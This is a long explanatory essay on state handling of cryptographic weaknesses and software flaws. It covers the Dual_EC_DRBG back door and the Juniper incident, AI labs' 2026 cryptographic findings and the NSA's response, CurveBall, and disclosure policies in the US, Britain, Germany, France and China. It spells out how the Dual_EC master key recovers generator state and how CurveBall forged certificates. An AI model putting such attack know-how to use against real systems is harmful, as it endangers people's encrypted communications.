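The generator works with points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together under special rules. Adding n copies of a point Q gives another point, nQ. Computing nQ is quick even when n is enormous, but nobody has published a practical way to find n from Q and nQ on a well-chosen curve. On the curve most often used with Dual_EC_DRBG, finding n would take about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published methods.

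The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, its state, and writes x(R) for the horizontal coordinate of a point R. Each time a device asks for random data, the generator calculates

s′ = x(sP)

output = x(s′Q), without its first 16 bits

It then uses s′ as the new state. Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ, and sees one output, which on this curve is 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes. That person tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. About half of them correspond to no point on the curve, and one of the rest gives the true point, s′Q. Multiplying this point by d gives

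d(s′Q) = s′(dQ) = s′P

The horizontal coordinate of s′P is the generator's next state. The attacker checks each guess against the next output, and can then calculate all later output until the device resets the generator.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why the trick works. Let Q be 5 and d be 3, so that P is 15. If s′ is 4, the attacker sees 4 × 5 = 20, multiplies by 3 and gets 60, which equals 4 × 15. Here anyone could recover s′ without knowing d by dividing 20 by 5, but nobody knows how to do that division on the curve, so d serves as a master key.

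The eavesdropper can often see some of the generator's output, because many protocols begin with each side sending the other an unencrypted random number. If the same generator then produces the secret key, the eavesdropper can work out the key from that number.

The danger depends on how the designer chose P and Q. A designer who picks a secret number first and uses it to calculate one point from the other can keep that number as a master key. To show good faith, the designer can derive the points by a public procedure that leaves no room for a secret. The NSA supplied both points, and the standard did not explain where Q came from. Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had described the possible back door in a patent application in January 2005, before NIST published the standard.

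Most cryptographers learned of the problem in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft gave a short talk at the Crypto conference. They had made their own Q with a known d, and needed only about 32 bytes of output to predict the rest. This showed that a master key could exist, though only the designer could know whether one did. Shumow and Ferguson said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door, and that they did not know whether the designer had been aware of the possibility.

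NIST kept the generator in its standard for nearly eight more years. Developers had little reason to choose it, since it was far slower than the alternatives and its output was slightly but measurably non-random. But the security company RSA had made it the default in its BSAFE programming library, so developers used it without choosing it.

In September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica reported, citing documents leaked by Snowden, that the NSA spent about $250 million a year on a program whose aims included influencing commercial products and encryption standards. The Times wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that Shumow and Ferguson found in Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. In December, Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million in a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default.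 RSA denied that it had ever meant to weaken its products. NIST removed the generator from its draft standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015.

Nobody outside the NSA has produced d, so the evidence that the agency holds it is circumstantial, but it is strong. The NSA designed the generator, chose the points without explanation and continued to support it after a public warning. Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, wrote in 2015 that its failure to drop support was "regrettable", but he did not say whether it had a master key.

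### Juniper and the replaced constant

A back door of this kind is better protected than an exploit such as EternalBlue. After 2007, everyone who followed cryptography knew about the possible back door but could not use it without the secret number d. An agency can also lose control of such a design in another way, as happened with Juniper's firewalls, which also create encrypted links between offices.

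Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to its ScreenOS software in 2008, with its own Q in place of the NSA's. The company intended a second generator to process the output before the device used it, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. Because of a programming error, the second generator never ran. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues worked this out in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016) by comparing old versions of the software.

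The same release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG also lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker who sees 32 bytes has one full output and the first two bytes of the next, which is just enough to test guesses about the generator's state. Checkoway and colleagues could not tell whether these changes were accidents.

The intruder who got into Juniper's code in 2012 replaced its Q with a new point, presumably made from a secret number the intruder knew. Because the program already contained the mechanism, the intruder only had to change one long constant, without stealing the NSA's d or adding suspicious new code. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015, more than three years later.

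Bloomberg News reported in 2021 that Juniper had added the generator because the US Defense Department, a major customer, insisted on it, and that investigators had linked the 2012 intrusion to a Chinese hacking group. The US government has not publicly confirmed either claim. Juniper has not shown how it made its original Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA could ever read this traffic. Reuters reported in 2020 that the NSA had told Senator Wyden's staff it had written a report on the lessons of the Juniper case but could not find it.

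If Bloomberg is right, the government pressed a supplier to adopt a design that allowed for a master key, and a foreign service then made its own. NOBUS reasoning was based on the difficulty of calculating d and did not account for someone who could edit the product.

### December 2026: the labs report first

The NSA helped design the weaknesses in DES and Dual_EC_DRBG or left them in place. In 2026, private companies discovered a weakness and brought it to the agency.

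Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without any previous contact. The common forms depend on problems too hard for ordinary computers, such as factoring very large numbers, as in RSA, or reversing a calculation on an elliptic curve. A large quantum computer could solve both. NIST has therefore standardized "post-quantum" methods based on other mathematics, and governments had planned to move to them over several years. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the American and British goal as the start of 2031.

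On December 5, 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

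Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. The companies withheld the later findings because people depend on the cryptography involved.

The public first heard of these findings from the government. On December 2 the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The same day the NSA joined the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing a calmer statement to industry and the public. Both texts use the administration's term "SI", for super intelligence, where most people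 would write AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed the discovery.

| Who spoke | Main audience | How they described the threat | What they urged or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, December 2 | Operators of classified and military systems | With quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | "Immediately accelerate" the move |
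| NSA with two other agencies, December 2 | Industry and the public | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | "Expeditiously upgrade" |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, December 5 | The public | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Move their own systems by mid-2027 |
| Britain's NCSC, quoted by Constantin | The press | "New" and "valid", but no immediate threat | — |

Officials at one agency thus called the danger significant and not immediate on the same day. The two descriptions are consistent because the NSA used the stronger phrase for the discoveries and quantum computers together, and was addressing people who guard secrets that must last for decades. It warned them that adversaries already collect encrypted messages to read later. A message that must stay secret until 2050 therefore needs better encryption long before anyone can break the present kind.

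The reassurances are also narrow. The three agencies denied a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which leaves open the possibility of an attack too expensive to use on more than a few targets. Anthropic and OpenAI denied an immediate threat "to the public", which leaves open a threat to a specific target such as an embassy. The statements would still be true if such an attack existed, but they do not show that one does.

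The companies' plans are better evidence of how serious the findings are than the adjectives used to describe them. The companies know what their models found, and they have moved their deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They would be unlikely to take on that expense if they thought the findings were harmless. The NSA's deadline was already coming. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, pointed out that a requirement under the agency's existing standards takes effect on January 1, which may explain some of the urgency in its notice.

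### Guessing which algorithms

Nobody would name the affected algorithms, so specialists tried to infer them from the NSA's technical guidance. In that guidance, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods not approved for government use, including some widely used to protect websites.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that the NSA still tolerated RSA and a 384-bit elliptic curve for the time being, but not the 256-bit curves that most websites and messaging apps use. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst replied in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that earlier NSA guidance had already specified RSA and the 384-bit curve, so the list would have been the same with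 or without a new attack.

Hurst's objection greatly weakens the inference, but other hints support it. Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the notice surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all fairly new. He later added that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which may mean only that an attack takes less work than it should. Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA, so Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than describing what he had learned.

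Dual_EC_DRBG usually ran on P-256. If Schneier's source is right and the attack ever becomes practical, other people could calculate the master key, d, from the published P and Q and use it to read old recordings of traffic that the generator had protected.

Other experts urged calm, including Rob Joyce, the former White House and NSA official, who said people were reading too much into the notices. Geller (2026) reported on December 3, in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that their models had found real weaknesses, but they did not confirm that anyone could yet use them to read messages. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*,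 that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, posted a short statement on December 3. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), privacy and security specialist Christopher Soghoian reports that the statement expressed confidence in NIST's post-quantum methods and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old ones. He complains that it named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. The NSA, which many cryptographers have distrusted since the Dual_EC_DRBG affair, had become the most useful official source of technical information.

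### What the NSA knew, and what it did in the meantime

The NSA knew of the findings before the public did, but it is uncertain how long before. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the government and the leading AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies are keeping the dates secret, so the specific weaknesses may have emerged at any point in those months.

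There is no public evidence that the NSA used the findings to gather intelligence during the interval, and no official statement denying it. Neither the agency nor the companies have said whether anyone has built a working attack, how much one would cost, or whether the NSA may use what the companies reported.

The public also does not know whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses itself. Soghoian calls this the question underneath the whole affair and says only people with access to classified information can answer it. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects the NSA had found them. He points out that the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015 while keeping RSA.

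The 2015 change puzzled cryptographers because the NSA kept a size of RSA that they considered about as strong as P-256. But the NSA also dropped the 128-bit version of AES, so it may have wanted larger security margins in general, and it said at the time that it was preparing for quantum computers. Since the change has several ordinary explanations, it is not evidence of a secret attack.

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, called the discovery "new", which is weak evidence on the other side. His agency is part of GCHQ and got its information from the NSA, which might not tell even a close ally about its best codebreaking. "New" can also mean new to the public. DES shows that an attack can stay secret for 16 years and then look like a new discovery.

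It is also unclear whether any formal review took place. Soghoian thinks the VEP probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The procedure suits flaws that a product's maker can patch, and a mathematical problem has no such maker. If he is right, the NSA could keep such a weakness secret without consulting the departments that represent banks and power stations. He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in that decision, because replacing the world's encryption in a rush is expensive and can bring down important systems.

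A software patch shuts out an exploit, but new encryption protects only new messages. An agency that disclosed a cryptographic weakness it could exploit would lose access to future traffic once everyone had switched, but it could still read what it had recorded under the old method. Each month of delay would also leave the public with more messages that no later upgrade could protect.

### Asking the companies to stop

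The government also asked the companies to pause their cryptographic research. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it. He could not establish whether all the companies had complied. Faisal (2026), summarizing a Reuters report in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, writes that Anthropic's work had been paused since October, that Google had nearly stopped in November, and that a report of OpenAI's pause appeared on November 30.

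The NSA may go further. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, also citing Reuters, reports that people doing sensitive work might need security clearances and that companies might have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Faisal adds that the NSA would see any significant finding first. The agency has not announced any rules.

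In the late 1970s the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, warned that open research on cryptography could harm national security. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publishing. Open research flourished anyway, and academics eventually rediscovered differential cryptanalysis, while researchers at private companies exposed the danger in Dual_EC_DRBG.

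A pause has a defensive purpose. Replacing the old encryption will take more than a few weeks, and until then an attack that leaks or is stolen by a spy helps only attackers. The companies accept part of this reasoning, since they have restricted access to their findings and are trying to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her argument. If foreign laboratories have models nearly as good, an American pause may delay the warning to people using the old encryption more than it delays an attack on them.

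Giving the NSA the first look is harder to justify as defense alone. A company could report a finding to NIST, CISA and the NSA at the same time, and the defenders would lose nothing. If the NSA sees every finding first, it will regularly know of weaknesses that nobody else in government has heard about, and no published rule limits what its codebreakers may do with them before it passes them on.

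## Where five countries put the two missions

When a signals intelligence agency is the first to learn of a flaw, its spies may know about it before anyone who works only on defense. A government can reduce this problem by giving the defensive mission to a separate agency, as Germany and France have done. Britain keeps both missions in one agency, and the United States largely does too. China requires companies to report flaws to the state, and its intelligence services can apparently see many of the reports.

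| Country | Main agency for foreign signals intelligence | Main defensive agency | Published rule for flaws the state finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA | NSA for military and classified systems, CISA for civilian ones | VEP charter, 2017 |
| Britain | GCHQ | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ | Equities Process, 2018 |
| Germany | Federal Intelligence Service (BND) | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), under the interior ministry | None |
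| France | Directorate-General for External Security (DGSE) | National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI), under the prime minister | None |
| China | Ministry of State Security and the military | Several bodies, including the industry ministry | None, but makers must report their own flaws to the state |

### The American plan to separate them

In December 2013, Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies proposed taking the defensive mission away from the NSA. Its Information Assurance Directorate would have become a new agency in the Defense Department that did not report to intelligence officials. The group would have preferred to move the directorate's staff to Homeland Security, but expected Congress to resist.

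The group feared that NSA hackers who had found a way into a product would oppose a patch that shut them out. It thought a spy agency would tend to undervalue its defenders, because a successful break-in produces intelligence that senior officials read, while a successful defense usually means nothing happens. It also worried that companies and academics, whose help the defenders needed, had come to doubt the NSA's commitment to defense.

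The group also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command. The White House rejected this before the group's report was public, according to the Associated Press story *White House to keep NSA, cyber oversight together* (2013). The emptywheel blog post *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President's Review Group Recommendation* (2016) inferred that the White House had acted early to head off the recommendation.

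Later proposals to split the NSA were mostly about separating it from Cyber Command. In 2016 Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, backed giving the two organizations separate leaders, according to Hoffman (2016), who summarized an NBC News report. Two years later General Nakasone, who then led both, recommended waiting until 2020, according to Defense One's *NSA-Cyber Command Chief Recommends No Split Until 2020* (2019). The split never happened, and it would still have left the NSA's defenders working for the head of a spy agency.

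Common Dreams' *President Obama's NSA Review Group Is Typical Administration Whitewash* (2013), an opinion article published the day before the group's report, argued that even moving the defenders out would probably not be enough. It described Homeland Security as a weak department and said defenders there would still have to argue against a general who controlled both spying and cyberattacks.

### The merger of 2016

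The NSA instead combined the operational parts of its Signals Intelligence and Information Assurance directorates in one Directorate of Operations, as part of the NSA21 reorganization it announced in February 2016 (NSA, 2016). *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations* (Volz, 2016) noted that the Review Group had wanted the agency to concentrate on foreign intelligence alone.

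Admiral Rogers had complained of "walls of granite" between the two directorates. According to Fortune (2016), supporters in Congress thought that people who break into networks and those who protect them would share information more easily in one organization. Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that in computer networks the line between collecting intelligence and protecting American information had almost disappeared. His remark supports the merger if the main problem is that the two sides know too little about each other's work, but it supports giving the defenders their own chief if the main problem is that the two sides want different things done with the same security flaw.

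Curtis Dukes, the last head of the Information Assurance Directorate, told reporters before the merger that "the mission will continue" (CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*). After retiring in February 2017, he said he feared that defense would get even less attention without a leader who reported directly to the NSA's director. He was defending his old directorate, but he was also now free to criticize the NSA.

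Dukes made the second remark in Reuters' *The WikiLeaks Hacking Dump Exposed a Big Disconnect Over Cyber Security* (2017). The article also reported, citing senior intelligence officials, that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programs went to offense. Ledgett, then the NSA's deputy director, confirmed the figure and agreed that the spending was lopsided.

"Offense" here was broad enough to include listening to communications, much of which needs no secret software flaw, as well as breaking into adversaries' computers and developing ways to disable infrastructure. The total also cannot have included everything the government spent on defense. Obama requested $19 billion for cybersecurity in his last budget. If that were the other 10 percent, federal cyber spending would have been $190 billion a year, almost four times the roughly $50 billion that Reuters gives for the whole secret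 intelligence budget in 2013. The officials probably left out what departments pay to secure their own networks.

The imbalance inside the intelligence agencies is better documented. Budget papers that Snowden leaked show 8 percent of the secret budget going to "enhanced cyber security" and 72 percent to collecting strategic intelligence and fighting violent extremism. Telling a company about a flaw costs almost nothing, so the budget affects disclosure indirectly. If most of the people who look for flaws are paid to find ways into foreign networks, they will look for the flaws most useful for spying and will have put work into them before any review begins.

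Some former NSA and White House officials defended the imbalance, telling Reuters that perfect defense is impossible and that money spent on penetrating enemy networks can stop attacks early and reveal who is behind them. Debora Plunkett, who ran the NSA's defensive mission from 2010 to 2014, wanted significantly more effort on defense because threats were growing so fast.

In October 2019 the NSA partly reversed the merger by opening a Cybersecurity Directorate under Anne Neuberger, who reported to the director. The new directorate differed from the old Information Assurance Directorate because it combined defenders with analysts who used foreign intelligence to study attackers. It gave the defensive mission a senior leader again after about three years without one.

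### CurveBall

Three months later, on January 14, 2020, Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, and credited the NSA with reporting it. Researchers named the flaw CurveBall.

The flaw concerned digital certificates, which are used to verify the identity of a website or of the company that wrote a program. A certificate authority signs them with a secret number, k. For the kind that CurveBall affected, the authority multiplies a standard point G on an elliptic curve by k and publishes the result, K = kG, as its public key. Others can use K to check a signature, but nobody has a practical way to calculate k from G and K.

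A certificate can also state which starting point, G, it uses. Windows checked that the public key, K, belonged to an authority it trusted, but did not properly check G. An attacker could therefore replace G with K and choose 1 as the secret number. Since 1 × K = K, the attacker then had a secret number that matched the trusted public key.

Suppose, using ordinary numbers, that G is 5 and k is 4, so K is 20, and that nobody can divide. An attacker who cannot find the 4 can still claim that the starting point G was 20 and the secret number k was 1. Windows accepted the signature because 20 matched the K it already had.

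An attacker could use the flaw to make a harmful program look as if a trusted company had signed it, or to impersonate a secure website and read the traffic. It affected Windows 10 and recent server versions, which the US military and other departments used widely. CISA ordered civilian agencies to patch their systems by January 29. Researchers published working exploits within two days of the patch.

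Many security specialists praised the NSA. Amit Yoran, a former head of the government's computer emergency team, called such a disclosure rare, if not unprecedented, according to OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. The public credit was probably newer than the disclosure itself, since the NSA had said for years that it disclosed about nine in ten of the flaws it reviewed. The agency continued the practice. In April 2021, for example, Microsoft credited it with reporting four flaws in the Exchange mail server.

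In OODA Loop, an author who claims to have helped write the US review process applauded the disclosure but asked what had prompted it, suggesting that the NSA might have had another way to attack the same part of Windows. The government said it had seen nobody exploiting the flaw, but the author pointed out that the NSA has little ability or authority to watch civilian networks inside the United States, so attackers could have been using the flaw there without the agency noticing.

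The author was also skeptical of the 90 percent disclosure rate. After the Shadow Brokers stole the NSA's tools, a former official said, the agency warned the affected companies because the exploits had already lost much of their intelligence value. If the agency counts disclosures like these, its rate partly reflects thefts. The author added that experts think it takes about two years to make full use of a new flaw, while the charter asks agencies to submit flaws only "as soon as is practicable". An agency could therefore get much of a flaw's value before disclosing it.

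CurveBall was also easier for the NSA to give up than EternalBlue. It did not by itself let an intruder take over a computer across a network. The attacker had to get between a target and a website, or persuade the target to run a program, and the forged certificate contained an unusual starting point that a careful investigator could recognize. An adversary who found the flaw could also have used it against the American military. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the agency would do with another flaw as useful as EternalBlue.

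### Britain's defensive arm inside GCHQ

Britain also reorganized in 2016, opening the NCSC that October as a part of GCHQ with its own chief executive, a public name and staff who talk openly to companies. According to the foreword to a paper by Hannigan (2019), who was GCHQ's director when the center opened, the most crucial decisions were to put the center inside the intelligence agency and to make part of its work open.

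GCHQ had been reporting flaws before then. According to *The British GCHQ has disclosed dozens vulnerabilities this year* (Paganini, 2016), a spokesperson said that GCHQ and its information security arm had disclosed more than 20 in roughly the first four months of 2016. At that pace GCHQ would have disclosed about 60 in a year, more than the 39 that all US agencies reported for fiscal 2023. But the years are far apart, the two governments may count differently, and neither figure includes the flaws that the government withheld.

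In November 2018 GCHQ published its Equities Process. Its starting position is that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. GCHQ may keep a flaw secret only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's web page on the process.

Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider a flaw first. Harder cases go to an Equity Board, which is usually chaired by someone from the NCSC and brings in other departments as needed. The board can pass a case to an oversight committee led by the NCSC's chief executive. If the decision is to keep a flaw secret, GCHQ reviews that decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

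In the United States, by contrast, the White House chairs the board and ten bodies have permanent seats. The British rules give defenders more influence over the chair but outsiders less say. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, a statement by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, welcomed the presumption of disclosure but noted that nearly all the decision-makers come from intelligence. The NCSC's chief executive is a defender but also works for GCHQ.

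The process exempts flaws that an allied agency has already considered and then shared, so a flaw that the NSA decides to keep can reach British spies without a British review. According to SecurityWeek, the process also exempts flaws that members of the public report to the NCSC. That exemption protects the defensive mission, because researchers can report flaws without worrying that GCHQ will keep them for spying.

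### What the British overseers found

In Britain, an independent body called IPCO regularly inspects the process, a safeguard that the United States lacks. GCHQ invited IPCO to oversee the process in 2018, and inspectors made two visits the following year. IPCO found that GCHQ decided carefully about individual flaws, but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of all the flaws it kept. IPCO also wanted the Foreign Secretary to have more oversight of the process.

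IPCO's next annual report, the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2020*, states that inspectors were satisfied with the decisions they reviewed and that senior officials at a board meeting had been open to challenge. But the written records did not give an outsider a coherent picture of how GCHQ had reached a decision. That weakens the praise a little, because inspectors who cannot follow the reasoning on paper have to rely on what officials tell them.

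The records had improved by January 2022. The inspectors then asked how the process dealt with flaws that other public bodies, such as the police, found or bought, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022*. In December 2022, new regulations gave IPCO a legal duty to oversee the process, which it had previously done at GCHQ's invitation.

The legal basis could matter if an agency refuses to cooperate. In an unrelated case, the Foreign Office withheld documents from the commissioner, who obtained them in September 2024 after formally requesting them under his power to compel disclosure. But IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among several duties the office has taken on without additional funding. The office's budget for 2025–26 is £15.3 million, about 4 percent less than the year before, and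 it warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

The reports for 2019, 2020 and 2022 do not give the number of flaws GCHQ reviewed, disclosed or kept, so the British public has to rely on an inspector's opinion. Americans have a count of disclosures for one year, but no comparable inspector.

The best-known flaw that Britain has disclosed is BlueKeep, which the NCSC reported to Microsoft in 2019. It let an attacker take over older Windows machines through the remote desktop service without a password, and a worm could have used it much as WannaCry used EternalBlue. Microsoft considered it dangerous enough to patch Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting five years earlier. Criminals later used BlueKeep to install cryptocurrency-mining software, but no outbreak like WannaCry followed.

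Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, thought that GCHQ deserved credit for reporting the BlueKeep flaw, however it had come to do so. But what the case shows about how the process works depends on the circumstances. If GCHQ disclosed the flaw at once, it gave up a tool that any spy agency would want. If it used the flaw and reported it only after an opponent had captured it, it behaved much as the NSA did with EternalBlue. GCHQ has not said whether either happened, or whether it caught someone else using the flaw.

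### Germany and France: separate agencies

Germany also once had both missions in one service. The BSI, which opened in 1991, grew out of a cipher office that had belonged to the BND. The BSI now answers to the interior ministry, while the BND answers to the chancellor's office.

Germany separated the BSI from its foreign intelligence service but put it under the interior ministry, which also supervises the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. Both of these hack into suspects' devices. Since 2017 the ministry has also run ZITiS, an office that develops technical tools for the police and the domestic service. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents showing that BSI staff had worked on police spyware, although the agency had publicly distanced itself from the project.

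Germans have argued for years about a rule for handling software flaws that the state knows about. In June 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint about police hacking in Baden-Württemberg, but said that the state has a duty to help protect people's computers. The authorities therefore have to weigh the danger of leaving a flaw unfixed against its value to an investigation, though the court did not require them to report every flaw.

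The coalition that took office that December promised to go further. Under its agreement, the state would not buy flaws or keep them open, every public body would have to report flaws to the BSI, and the BSI would become more independent. That independence was important for the other two promises because researchers and officials might hesitate to report flaws to an agency whose minister also wants the police to have hacking tools.

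Police and intelligence officials wanted to be able to keep some flaws secret, because they often have no other way to read a suspect's encrypted messages. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without passing the reporting duty. The government that took office in May 2025 has put more emphasis on letting the authorities act against attackers' own computers. Germany separated its defensive agency more than thirty years ago, but it still has no published procedure for deciding what to do with a flaw that the BND or the police find.

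France has separated the missions more fully. ANSSI, founded in 2009, reports to the prime minister through the national security secretariat, while the DGSE belongs to the armed forces ministry. A 2018 government review contrasted this with the American and British model and argued that separation makes companies more willing to accept the state's help.

French law supports that role. Since 2016, people have been able to report flaws to ANSSI in good faith without the agency passing their names to prosecutors. A 2023 law also requires software makers to tell ANSSI about significant flaws in their products. ANSSI's separation from the DGSE protects what people report to it, but France has not published any rule that makes the DGSE share the flaws it discovers.

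The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes the position of these agencies more important. It requires makers to tell a designated national response team within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This duty is due to apply from September 11, 2026. In 2023 dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that the reports would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws that spies could misuse or thieves could steal. In Germany and France the reports go to teams in the BSI and ANSSI. In a country whose response team belongs to an intelligence agency, that agency would receive them directly.

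### China: the state hears first

China's rules cover far more flaws. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone is exploiting it. They usually won't have a patch by then. The rules also forbid researchers from publishing details before a patch exists, except in special circumstances, and from sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

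The rules also have a defensive purpose. They require makers to fix flaws promptly and warn their customers, and a government that knows about a flaw early can protect its own networks. But the rules do not stop the state from using the reports for espionage.

In a 2023 study, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports go. The industry ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency team, which passes vulnerability information to partners including the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security. Other partners were a security company and a university with past links to military hacking. The study showed that intelligence officers have a way to get the reports, but not how many they use.

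Earlier evidence comes from a separate flaw database that the Ministry of State Security itself runs. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that this database usually listed newly public flaws faster than the American one, but was slower with some of the most dangerous. The company concluded that the ministry was checking whether those flaws would be useful for hacking before listing them. The database listed one dangerous Microsoft Office flaw almost two months late, and a group linked to China was using the flaw during the delay. In 2018 Recorded Future reported that the database's operators had changed the original publication dates of at least 267 flaws, which hid the delays.

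The changed dates are strong evidence that someone wanted to hide the pattern. But the flaws were already public elsewhere and most had patches, so the delay mainly hurt Chinese users who relied on their own government's warnings. The episode shows that spies influenced a defensive service four years before the reporting rule existed.

Microsoft said in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that Chinese state hackers had used more zero-days in the past year, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the mandatory reporting rule. The timing fits, but better detection or a growing hacking force could also explain the increase. Later counts do not show a steady rise. Google's researchers attributed seven zero-days to Chinese state groups in 2022, twelve in 2023 and five in 2024. Nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report to a state attack.

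One case shows how the government expects companies to behave. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of online services use. The engineer reported the flaw to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which researchers elsewhere regard as good practice. The industry ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told it about the flaw. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the strict 48-hour duty did not clearly apply.

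In 2025 Microsoft investigated whether details of flaws in its SharePoint software had leaked from its early-warning program for security firms. Chinese groups had begun attacking the flaws around the time of the first patch. Microsoft has not confirmed a leak, but that August it stopped sending sample attack code to participants in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. China's reporting rule has therefore left Chinese security firms with less help in protecting their customers.

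The NSA reportedly wants a first look at American AI companies' cryptographic findings. That would partly resemble the Chinese rule, since a company would have to tell an intelligence agency about a weakness before most defenders knew. The NSA's arrangement would cover a much narrower field, but the Chinese rule at least sends the reports to a civilian ministry first.

### Arguments for keeping the missions together

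Supporters of a combined agency say that attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Knowing how real intruders work helps defenders protect a network, and spies can learn this by breaking into the intruders' computers. Schneier's *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense* quotes an account of the NSA doing this to a group of Chinese hackers. The agency obtained the group's source code, new tools and information about the exploits it was using, and American defenders then used this to improve automatic protections.

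That is a real benefit, but spies can send such information to another agency. The Review Group recognized this argument and wanted the two sides to keep working together after a separation. Secrecy rules and rivalry might slow the exchange, however. Britain's NCSC can move staff into and out of secret work, which would be harder for an agency such as ANSSI.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave a better argument, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. He said that if the NCSC were separate, the rest of the intelligence community would still look for flaws, but the NCSC would be much less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them. In Germany, for example, the BSI has no general right to see the flaws the BND finds.

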